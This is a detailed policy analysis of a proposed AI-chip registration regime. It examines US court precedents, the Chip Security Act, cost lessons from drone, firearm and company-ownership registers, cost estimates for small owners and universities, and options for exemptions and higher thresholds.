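In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require shops to report large purchases of AI chips. But two of the six justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise substantial constitutional questions. $10,000 in 1974 is worth about $65,000 today, not far below the $76,000 launch price of 38 RTX 5090s. A duty to report anyone who bought three cards for $6,000 would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

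The banking rule also shows how a requirement can expand without any new decision. The reporting level stayed at $10,000 for decades while prices rose, so banks had to report transactions of less and less real value. As hardware improves, a fixed chip limit would have a similar effect.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) would limit how officials could inspect sellers' records. The city required hotels to keep details of their guests and show them to the police on demand. The Court left the record-keeping requirement in place but struck down the inspections, because a hotel owner who refused had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. A chip seller or small cloud host could expect the same protection. The government might argue that the chip trade is one of the closely regulated industries that get less protection, but the Court said it had recognised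 only four, including mining and firearms sales, and declined to add hotels.

Owners at home have even stronger protection. Since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), even a housing inspector has needed a warrant if the resident refuses entry, although a judge can grant one for a whole area without evidence against a particular household. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to measure a home's heat with a thermal camera. Officials therefore couldn't scan a neighbourhood's garages for heat from graphics cards without a warrant. The United States already applies such limits to treaty inspections, since the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to have the owner's consent or a warrant.

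In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), Miles Haynes was charged with possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The duty to register applied mainly to people who had obtained such weapons illegally and would confess to a crime by registering, so the Court accepted the constitutional right against self-incrimination as a complete defence. A chip register would apply mostly to people who had bought their hardware lawfully and could not use this defence. An individual who missed the 120-day deadline might be able to, if registering late meant admitting an offence. Congress solved the problem for firearms by barring the use of registration details as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences, and the Court upheld the amended law in *United States v. Freed* (1971). A chip law could include the same protection, which would also encourage late owners to register. Universities and companies would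 not benefit, because the right against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals.

Together, these cases allow a register of large owners and reports on large sales. They would make it difficult to search homes without a warrant or to punish sellers who ask for a judge's opinion. They don't prevent Congress from lowering the limit, so protection against expansion would have to come from the statute itself.

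### Location checks on exported chips

The closest thing to chip tracking in current American legislation is the Chip Security Act, a bill to detect AI chips that smugglers divert to China. An early version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined the covered products by their export-control categories, and TechPowerUp reported that these included some gaming cards, such as the RTX 5090. In the headline of *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs*, PC Gamer mocked the idea that the Chinese government might use the power of a reader's RTX 4090.

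Later drafts moved away from this. One amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives would have let the Department of Commerce narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. A fuller version from June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres and exempts chips in the United States from all its requirements. An American with a room full of RTX 5090s would be exempt on both grounds, and a gamer in another country on the first. A hobbyist in Germany who bought a second-hand H100 might be covered, because the text includes transfers within foreign countries.

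The checks are also milder than many gamers feared. The Department of Commerce could choose among inspections, written assurances from a reliable company and location signals. With location signals, a chip exchanges messages with a server at a known place. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. That may be enough to distinguish one country from another, but it can't identify a house or reveal what the chip is computing. Huizenga's text also says it does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware.

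In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association called these measures untested and potentially infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA representatives told him the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

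The bill is now close to becoming law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate planned to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of measures on chip sales to China on 3 December. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes the chair's approval as the last one needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, so the exclusion of gaming cards could still change.

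Some supporters of a treaty already hope to use records of chip exports to help verify it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed by a House committee in March allows but does not require the Department of Commerce to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. She wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. Critics who fear expansion could fairly cite this as an example of a list made for one purpose being proposed for another. Under Huizenga's text, however, the department can adjust the definition only to keep it limited to data-centre products. Congress would have to pass a new law to include a gaming card or a computer in an American home.

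## What registration has cost elsewhere: drones, rifles and small companies

No government has run a register of AI chips like the one MIRI proposes, so the best evidence of its cost comes from registers of other things that ordinary people and small firms own, especially drones in the United States, rifles and shotguns in Canada, and small American companies. Most drone owners and most one-owner companies could complete the form cheaply. The larger problems were overspending by the Canadian government, doubts about how complete the lists were, and a policy reversal that wasted work American companies had already done.

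### Drones in the United States

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register if they owned a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Owners entered their name, address and email on a website, read some safety advice and paid $5. Each received one number to mark on all their drones and had to renew it every three years. In *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, FAA economists Morris and Thurston (2015) estimated that registering would take five minutes, which they valued at about $1.60. They expected the website to cost the government $21.2 million through 2020.

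The alternative was the paper system that the FAA used for ordinary aircraft. Each aircraft needed its own application, which took 30 minutes, required proof of ownership and cost the FAA $22 to process. Because of a backlog, owners waited about 22 working days for a certificate. Morris and Thurston calculated that registering hobby and commercial drones this way would cost owners and the government $775.4 million over the same period, about 14 times the $55.6 million for the website. MIRI's draft, with its serial numbers and prior approval of transfers, is closer to the paper system.

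The hobbyist John Taylor challenged the rule in a petition filed on Christmas Eve 2015, *Taylor v FAA*, arguing that a 2012 law barred the FAA from regulating model aircraft. A federal appeals court agreed in *Taylor v. Huerta* in May 2017 and struck down the registration requirement for hobbyists. Congress restored it that December in the annual defence act. The dispute was about who had the authority to create the register, so the small burden on owners did not keep the requirement from being struck down.

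It is unclear how many hobbyists complied. Morris and Thurston assumed that everyone would, and their forecast implied about 1.65 million hobbyist registrations by the end of 2017. DRONELIFE (2018) reported just over 873,000 in March 2018. The cumulative total did not pass 1.65 million until 2025. Some owners must have ignored the rule, but the economists may also have overestimated sales, and hobbyists did not have to register for seven months of 2017.

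Only about 323,000 hobbyists had a current registration in 2025, according to the FAA's latest forecast, though the agency's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) gives 371,334 for that November. The FAA can't count the drones in use directly, partly because one registration can cover several, and its estimates for 2025 range from 0.41 million to 1.93 million. Records this imprecise may be good enough to find the owner of a crashed drone, but an inspectorate that wanted to know where every large cluster was would need much more detail from each owner.

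The drone register also became more demanding. In 2015 the FAA did not ask hobbyists for serial numbers, but said it might later. It now requires them for drones with built-in Remote ID, a system that broadcasts a drone's identity and location while it flies. The FAA has fully enforced the Remote ID rule since March 2024, and drones without the equipment may fly only in designated areas. Chip owners who fear that a register would lead to location tracking can fairly cite this precedent, although the FAA made the change through a new rule and had a safety reason specific to aircraft.

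### Rifles and shotguns in Canada

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 extended registration from handguns and other restricted weapons to ordinary rifles and shotguns, known as long guns. Owners also needed a licence. Long-gun registration began in December 1998, and owners had until January 2003 to register. The government charged a small registration fee, which it later dropped.

The government had planned to recover almost all its costs from fees. In 1995 the Department of Justice told Parliament that the programme would cost 119 million Canadian dollars and bring in $117 million, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). By 2000 the department expected to spend at least $1 billion by 2004–05 and collect $140 million after refunds, a Canadian House of Commons committee reported.

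The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded in 2002 that the department running the country's firearms programme had not given Parliament enough information to scrutinise it. The office abandoned its audit of the programme's finances because the data were unreliable. In 2006 it reported the government's own figure for the net cost, which was $946 million from 1995 to March 2005, while the original estimate had implied $2 million. Owners had by then registered about seven million guns, so the programme had cost about $135 for each one. That overstates the cost of registration alone, because the money also paid for licensing about two million people.

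Part of the overspending was on computers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) describes a replacement computer system that was significantly over budget and would cost at least $90 million. Work on it had begun before the necessary legislation and regulations were in place, and delays accounted for about a third of the total. A chip register could easily run over budget for the same reason. Programmers would have to start building it before lawyers had settled what it should record, because MIRI sets a 120-day deadline and the precise definition of an AI chip is still unwritten.

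The auditors also worried about the quality of the data, which depended on volunteers to verify entries. Chips should be easier to record accurately, since each has a serial number that its manufacturer also has on file.

Nobody had a reliable count of the guns in Canada, so the share that owners registered is unknown. Parliament abolished the long-gun register in 2012 and ordered the government to destroy the records. Quebec sued to keep the data on its own residents but lost in the Supreme Court in 2015. It then set up its own register, and owners had to provide the information again.

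### Small American companies

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to stop criminals from hiding behind companies with secret owners. It required most small companies to report who owned or controlled them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Companies had to give each owner's name, date of birth and address, with an image of an identity document, and report any change within 30 days. Filing was free, but wilful failure to file could lead to two years in prison. The law exempted 23 types of organisation, including banks and insurers.

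FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) estimated that a company with one owner would need 90 minutes for its first report, and that 59% of companies were this simple. The Journal of Accountancy cites an estimate of nearly 11 hours for companies with complex structures. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Rule Fact Sheet* gave a cost of about $85, or $57 an hour for 90 minutes' work.

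The average cost was much higher. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, gives the official estimate for the rule as $22.8 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year. First reports accounted for $21.7 billion of the first-year cost, or $666 for each of the 32.6 million companies that FinCEN expected to file, nearly eight times the advertised figure. Even 11 hours at $57 an hour would cost only $627, so the official total must include more than companies' own time, presumably payments to lawyers and accountants.

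A government could make the same mistake with chips by publicising the cost of completing the form while ignoring the cost of finding out whether one has to. An owner of three Mac Studios would need to know whether their shared memory counts, and a tenant in a data centre would need to know what the other tenants own. FinCEN published more than 120 answers to common questions, and its contact centre opened more than 355,000 enquiries, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). The inspector general also received 13 complaints about apparent frauds, most involving a fake government organisation that sent official-looking forms.

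FinCEN began accepting reports in January 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file. According to PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*, companies had submitted about 9.5 million reports a month before the deadline and were adding a million a week. At that rate, about 43% would have filed on time. Many more might have filed in the last few days, but a court suspended the requirement on 3 December. MIRI's draft would give chip owners a third as much time to comply.

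Two courts had blocked the law by January 2025, but both injunctions had lapsed or been stayed by late February. In March the Treasury announced that it would not punish American companies for failing to file, and an interim rule from FinCEN (2025) exempted them. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), this exempted about 99% of the companies covered, leaving about 124,000 out of 32.5 million. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* notes that a federal appeals court reversed an Alabama ruling against the law in December 2025. The government still made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and announced in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it would delete the information Americans had supplied.

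By the end of 2025, FinCEN had received more than 16 million reports. That is about half the number of companies originally covered, but some reports may have been updates, so the share of companies that complied could be lower. At $85 each, the reports cost about $1.4 billion to prepare. Investigators made little use of them. Six federal agencies had access in the trial phase, and GAO found that their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026.

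The two American registers therefore suggest that political and legal support matters as much as the cost of filing a form. A chip register might last longer if it came from a treaty that other countries were also enforcing. But if a later government withdrew from the treaty, owners would not recover what they had spent, and those who had moved their servers would have lost far more than $85.

### Quarterly reports from the largest AI companies

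The closest American precedent for registering AI hardware never took effect. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from anyone who owned or planned a cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, or who planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), owners would email the bureau about their plans for the next six months. They would have 30 days to answer its questions about cybersecurity, safety tests and who possessed the trained models. An owner that no longer met the threshold would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

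The bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them large, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or $19,000 at FinCEN's rate of $57 an hour. A company with 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each would have spent $2.5 billion on chips, and the reports would cost less than a thousandth of 1% of that. For an owner with three servers, the same 333 hours would take one employee two months.

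Even so, CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden for both companies and the bureau. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

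### An estimate for a chip register

These precedents allow an estimate of what a chip register would cost its users. The figures below are original, unofficial estimates based on illustrative assumptions. They cover a smaller owner with three servers of eight H100s each, and a university with 30 such servers, 25 in a central cluster and five belonging to research groups. Both value staff time at $57 an hour.

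The lighter version is a yearly notice that lists each owner's chips, their location and their connections. If the small owner spends four hours learning the rules, one hour checking each server and one hour filing, the total is eight hours, or $456. The university would spend the same time learning the rules and filing, but it would need 30 hours for checking and another two hours for each of the ten departments it has to ask what they own. Its total would be 55 hours, or $3,135.

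The heavier version follows MIRI's draft and requires a new filing every 90 days, notice of transfers, inspection and a move to a declared facility. The table gives the hours for the first full year.

| Task | Hours each time | Times, three servers | Times, university | Hours, three servers | Hours, university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules and designing a procedure | 90 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
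| Asking a department what it owns | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Checking a server's entry | 1 | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Filing an update | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Giving notice of a transfer | 3 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Answering an inspector's question | 2 | 12 | 120 | 24 | 240 |
| Moving and reinstalling a server | 16 | 3 | 30 | 48 | 480 |
| Total | | | | 181 | 990 |

The 90 hours for learning and design match what the Commerce Department's estimate for cloud providers implies. The number of transfers is based on the assumption that owners replace 5% of their chips each year. The number of questions from inspectors is a guess, since nobody knows how closely inspectors would watch small owners.

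Staff time would cost the small owner $10,317 and the university $56,430. Both would also have to pay for space in another building. If each H100 accounts for one kilowatt, as in Koopmanschap and Barten's example, and hosting costs $100 a month per kilowatt more than keeping the server on site, this would add $28,800 a year for the small owner and $288,000 for the university.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and rounds the totals to the nearest $100.

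| Assumption | Total, three servers | Total, university |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $39,100 | $344,400 |
| Staff time costs $118 an hour, the Commerce Department's rate for a manager | $50,200 | $404,800 |
| Inspectors ask four times as many questions | $43,200 | $385,500 |
| A standard procedure cuts learning and design to 10 hours | $34,600 | $339,900 |
| The servers stay where they are | $7,600 | $29,100 |

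Relocation is by far the largest cost, with moving and hosting making up 81% of the small owner's total and 92% of the university's. Hosting would also recur every year, unlike most of the learning and moving. Letting servers stay in place would therefore save owners much more than simplifying the paperwork. The small owner would have to spend 69 full working days a year with a visiting inspector before that cost as much as relocation.

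The hosting price is also the least certain of the important figures. It would be zero for owners whose servers are already in a data centre that becomes a declared facility, and could be much higher for the rest if they all needed space at once.

At $400,000 a server, the yearly notice would cost a trivial share of the hardware's value, 0.04% for the small owner and 0.03% for the university. FinCEN's average was eight times its advertised figure, but even if the notice's true cost were higher by the same factor, it would be about 0.3% for the small owner. The full duties would cost the small owner 3.3% of its hardware's value in the first year and the university 2.9%, or 0.6% and 0.2% without relocation.

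These totals leave out lost computing time. If servers last five years, switching off the small owner's three servers would waste about $4,600 of their value each week. The totals also exclude legal advice, transport and the authority's own spending. With 10,000 owners, a website as expensive as the FAA's would cost about $2,100 per owner over six years, and inspections would add to that. Canada's experience is a reason to be cautious about any official forecast of such costs.

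### How chips differ

Chips would be easier to register than guns, drones or companies in several respects. Far fewer owners would be above the threshold than the millions who had to register in Canada and the United States. Their hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so even a few days of paperwork would add little to what they have spent. The owner of a $500 drone might reasonably resent a fee or a long form, which may explain why the FAA worked hard to keep the process short.

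Sales records would also help an authority find unregistered owners. Many Canadian guns were decades old, and no seller could say who had them. But a few companies make almost all data-centre chips and sell them through a limited number of server manufacturers and distributors. An authority could compare owners' declarations with these companies' records and contact buyers who had not registered. That should produce a more complete list than the drone register, at least for new chips. It would work less well for consumer graphics cards and second-hand hardware, which many more sellers handle.

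The disadvantage is that a cluster can change much faster than the other things governments register. A rifle changes little, and most small companies keep the same owners for years, but a technician can move a server or connect two machines in an afternoon. Either change could make a cluster subject to the rules or put its entry out of date. If an owner reconfigured a cluster the day after filing, the register could be wrong for the next 89 days. Requiring a new report after every change would fix this, but would be hard on universities, where staff and students often rearrange equipment. A register of only purchases and locations would be easier to keep accurate, but inspectors would then have to check the connections themselves.

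## Exemptions for small quantities and for universities

Lawmakers who want to spare small owners can exempt small quantities, exempt universities or companies with little revenue, permit particular uses, allow more time to comply, or set a higher chip threshold. US export controls and state AI laws use several of these approaches. But all of those rules begin far above 16 H100-equivalents, and an exemption that does little harm at a high threshold can leave a large gap at a low one.

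### A yearly allowance for small buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, contained the most detailed exemption for small quantities of AI chips. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions. Outside the United States and 18 close allies, most large buyers would have had to share their country's quota of about 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027. Buyers of small quantities were exempt from both the licence and the quota.

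The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let each customer import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26,900,000 per calendar year. That is 1,698 H100s, at 15,840 TPP each. The customer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance and would not pass the chips to prohibited users, and the exporter had to email a copy of the certification to the bureau within 30 days of shipping. Shipments of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 202 H100s, also required advance notice. These duties were much lighter than a licence application, but even a customer who bought one chip under the exemption had to sign the certification.

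The exemption excluded China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, along with companies based there. According to the bureau's notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, it also excluded sales through distributors, so a foreign college that normally bought its servers from a local reseller would have needed another supplier or a different exemption. The allowance covered fewer chips with each new generation. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, calculated that it covered fewer than 500 GB300s, a Blackwell chip that NVIDIA was about to release.

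Patel and colleagues called the exemption a loophole. They thought smugglers might already be buying chips in small quantities and could continue, though with more of a paper trail. If 59 front companies each used the full allowance, they could import 100,000 H100s in a year. The rule added up purchases from all sellers and defined the customer as the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries shared one allowance. This prevented the simplest version of the scheme but would have been much less effective against companies that hid their common owner. Patel and colleagues noted that the Chinese company Huawei had used a complicated network of shell companies to buy other restricted technology.

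Nobody found out how well these safeguards worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Department of Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, as the department acknowledged to Congress's audit office, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a representative of the semiconductor industry's trade association said some companies had heard that they could still use the rule's exemptions. A small buyer without a trade lawyer would have struggled to know whether to rely on them.

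### The 2026 draft and its successor

The department's next proposal had a higher threshold but more procedural requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* describes a draft that would have required American approval for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips. Shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received a simplified review and might have qualified for limited exemptions. Buyers of more chips would have needed clearance before applying for a licence, and might have had to disclose their business activities and accept inspections. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, the department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to EMSNow's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

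By Patel and colleagues' speed figure, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the earlier yearly allowance. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 and that an official described it as preliminary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule removes several exemptions and keeps one for chip manufacturing. The yearly allowance therefore appears to be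 gone, so a Malaysian university that wants one H100 server may need a licence.

The new rule sets its own quantity threshold for chips that customers use remotely. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that since 2009 the government had not treated renting out computing power as an export. A company that could not legally import chips could therefore use the same chips in another country.

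### Why export rules can start higher

The table compares these thresholds with MIRI's. The last column uses the assumptions in MIRI's draft, which are 8-bit numbers and half the theoretical speed.

| Rule or proposal | H100-equivalents | Multiple of MIRI's limit | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 16 | 1 | 2 years |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | 758 | 47 | 15 days |
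| Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance | 1,698 | 106 | 7 days |
| Simplified review in the 2026 draft | about 3,800 | about 240 | 3 days |

The Diffusion Rule allowed the export of 1,700 H100s without a licence, about a hundred times MIRI's limit of 16, but its controls on models also began at a training threshold a hundred times higher. At the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, 1,698 H100s would take 1.9 years, almost exactly as long as 16 would take to reach MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴. The bureau set its allowance well below the number of chips needed to train the most advanced models. The larger allowance is therefore not evidence that MIRI's limit is too low. A treaty that banned only training above 10²⁶ operations could leave 1,600 chips unregistered with the same two-year margin.

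The allowance was also less strict than this comparison suggests, because it limited each year's imports, not the total a customer held. A customer who used a full allowance in December and another in January would have had almost 3,400 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a year.

Export controls can also tolerate more mistakes. If a smuggler obtains 1,700 chips, a rival country gains some computing power, but the controls may still have kept hundreds of thousands of chips out of its reach. MIRI's researchers believe that one undetected project could eventually kill everyone, so their limit has much less room for error. Yet it would be harder to enforce, because export officials have shipments to check, while MIRI's limit covers chips that people already own and that may never cross a border.

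### Universities and companies with little revenue

Two American state laws impose different duties on different kinds of developers. One is California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Developers with lower revenue must still publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

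New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, excludes accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's more closely, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

The university exemption removes very little burden, because the training threshold already excludes almost every university. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that thresholds of this kind let regulators concentrate on potentially dangerous models without burdening academics, small companies and individual researchers. The H100s and H200s in Harvard's Kempner cluster would need about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The University of Texas at Austin, with Blackwell chips equal to about 9,000 H100s, could do it in four months, but few universities have a similar cluster.

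At MIRI's threshold, the same exemption would cover many institutions and leave a much larger gap. Austin's chips could pass the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in about 31 hours, and Harvard's in about two weeks. Leaving such clusters unregistered would be hard to reconcile with the case for a 16-chip limit. New York's restriction to academic research would help only if inspectors could tell what the chips were being used for. Exempting render farms raises the same difficulty.

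An exemption for accredited universities would also not cover similar organisations. CSIRO, Australia's science agency, does public research but is not a university, so it would have to register its chips while the University of Melbourne would not.

Lending creates another problem. If an exemption depended on ownership, the H100s that Lenovo lent to the University of North Carolina might not qualify. If it depended on who operated the chips, a company could install servers at a friendly university and pay for research it wanted.

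The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed a similar problem with models. It made anyone who acquired all the rights to a model responsible for the developer's duties, so a company could not have escaped the law by having a university train a model and then taking it over. Such a rule is harder to apply to chips, because a server can have a different user every hour without changing owners. A chip rule could instead follow the November export rule, which is based on who receives the computing power and who ultimately owns the customer. The exempt university would then have to identify outside users and record how much computing power they used, so it would lose part of the relief.

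A revenue test suits hardware even less. At Rahman's prices, a startup with $1 billion from investors could install about 20,000 H100s before selling anything. It would count as a small company under California's test, yet its chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours. Many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, so a test based on revenue alone would treat them as large owners.

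Revenue would be a better basis for deciding who pays. The government could require owners with little revenue to register like everyone else, but cover the cost of moving and hosting their servers. Under the previous section's estimate, the owner of three servers would then spend about $7,600 in the first year instead of $39,100, and all the chips would stay on the register. For 10,000 such owners, the government would pay about $315 million that year, a large sum that the owners would otherwise have to pay themselves.

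### Approved uses

Article IV of MIRI's draft lets the inspectorate approve exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its head considers safe. Exceptions could allow supervised training runs above 10²⁴ operations and create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The United States or China could veto any exception.

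These exceptions relax the limits on training but not the duties of owning the chips. A hospital with one B200 server would still have to register it and perhaps move it to another building, even if the inspectorate had approved all medical AI. The exceptions would mainly benefit companies with much more hardware, such as a developer of self-driving cars that wanted to exceed the training limit. A small firm would benefit somewhat from the presumption of approval, since a B200 server can perform 10²² operations in less than a week. But Article IV sets no procedure for the firm to request an exception and no deadline for an answer.

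A permitted project could become a loophole if it produced a more general model. A medical model that reads patients' notes has to understand language, and a developer could describe a broad language model as a medical one. The draft reduces this risk by letting the inspectorate request copies of a model during training and pause the training if the model shows worrying abilities. Developers may also use only methods from an approved list unless they have an exception, and inspectors have to check the code. Scher and colleagues accept that their definition of AI may be too broad and say it should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. A clearer definition would still not spare the hospital, because its duties depend on its chips rather than its software.

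The export rule of November 2026 includes an activity exemption that is already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not require a licence under its remote access control for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shops and social media show their users, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption probably saves some large companies a lot of trouble, but like an exemption for rendering, it works only if someone keeps checking what the chips are used for.

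### More time for small owners

MIRI's idea of starting with data centres that have more than 100,000 chips and working down to smaller ones would act as a temporary exemption for everyone else. It would help owners who, like the University of Sydney, need more than 120 days to move their work elsewhere.

The danger of a longer deadline depends on how many chips it covers. A cluster of 100 H100s would need 117 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner with a one-year deadline could complete three prohibited runs before an inspector arrived. A cluster of 17 could not finish one run in that time. The ban on training would apply throughout, but the inspectorate would have few ways to detect violations at sites it had not yet listed.

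Separate deadlines would reduce this risk. Small owners could register within 120 days and have a year or more to move their servers. The inspectorate would have the serial numbers early, which would make it harder to hide chips afterwards. Owners could still buy more chips before registration began, but the Diffusion Rule partly addressed this problem. According to Patel and colleagues, shipments counted towards its limits from January 2025, even though companies had four months to comply. An importer would therefore have gained no extra allowance by ordering early.

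Some owners might never have to move their chips if they were given a long enough waiver. Scher and colleagues write that bringing chips together may become unnecessary once the chips can support secure remote monitoring. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop the technology, but report no significant progress in the year after that estimate. They are optimistic that adding it to existing chips would take another one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips. A waiver lasting until the technology was installed could therefore run for three to seven years or longer, with power meters and visits in the meantime. Since relocation is the largest cost for small owners, even a temporary waiver would be valuable.

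Scher and colleagues cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for adapting rules to what inspectors can check. The treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit the size of those tests until 1974. By the same reasoning, an AI treaty could exempt clusters of fewer than 100 chips until inspectors had a reliable way to find them, which would be more generous than setting a later deadline. MIRI would presumably reply that countries already had nuclear weapons, whereas its treaty is meant to stop superintelligence from ever being built.

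### Raising the limit to 64

The simplest way to spare small owners is to raise the threshold for everyone. One reader of MIRI's proposal suggested 64 H100s. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match one. He thought 50 years would be a sufficient margin and assumed that better methods might cut the necessary computation by a factor of ten. At half of an H100's 16-bit speed, that works out at

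5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50 years × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 64 chips.

MIRI answered that the disagreement was mostly about the right limit for training, and that the calculation should use the faster 8-bit speed. With that correction, the reader's criteria give about 32 chips. His allowance for better methods may also be too small. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a tenfold reduction takes just over two years, so the 50-year margin depends on an effective ban on research. But his objection to the training limit itself, which many existing models exceed, is still valid.

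The table shows how each limit would affect MIRI's three training thresholds, at the draft's price of about $31,250 a chip.

| Unregistered H100s | Price of chips | 10²² operations (monitoring begins) | 10²³ operations (limit for further training of existing models) | 10²⁴ operations (new training banned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 32 | $1 million | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |
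| 64 | $2 million | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |

Six months is a practical length for a training project, but two years would discourage most people. More chips can also train a larger model without moving data to slower storage. At about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, the limit is 80 billion parameters for 16 H100s and 320 billion for 64. Someone breaking the rules by splitting a project among several sites would need a quarter as many sites if each had 64 chips instead of 16.

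A higher limit would exempt most of the small owners in the earlier sections if the memory limit rose in proportion, from 1,280 GB to 5,120 GB. North Carolina, with its 28 H100s, would be exempt, as would a firm with three B200 servers, the old mining farm and all of the home set-ups. An owner would need 152 RTX 5090s to cross the new limit. The effect on larger universities would vary. Of the nine Australian organisations, Sydney and Western Australia would be exempt, while CSIRO, Melbourne and Adelaide would still have to register. The other four would depend on their mix of chips.

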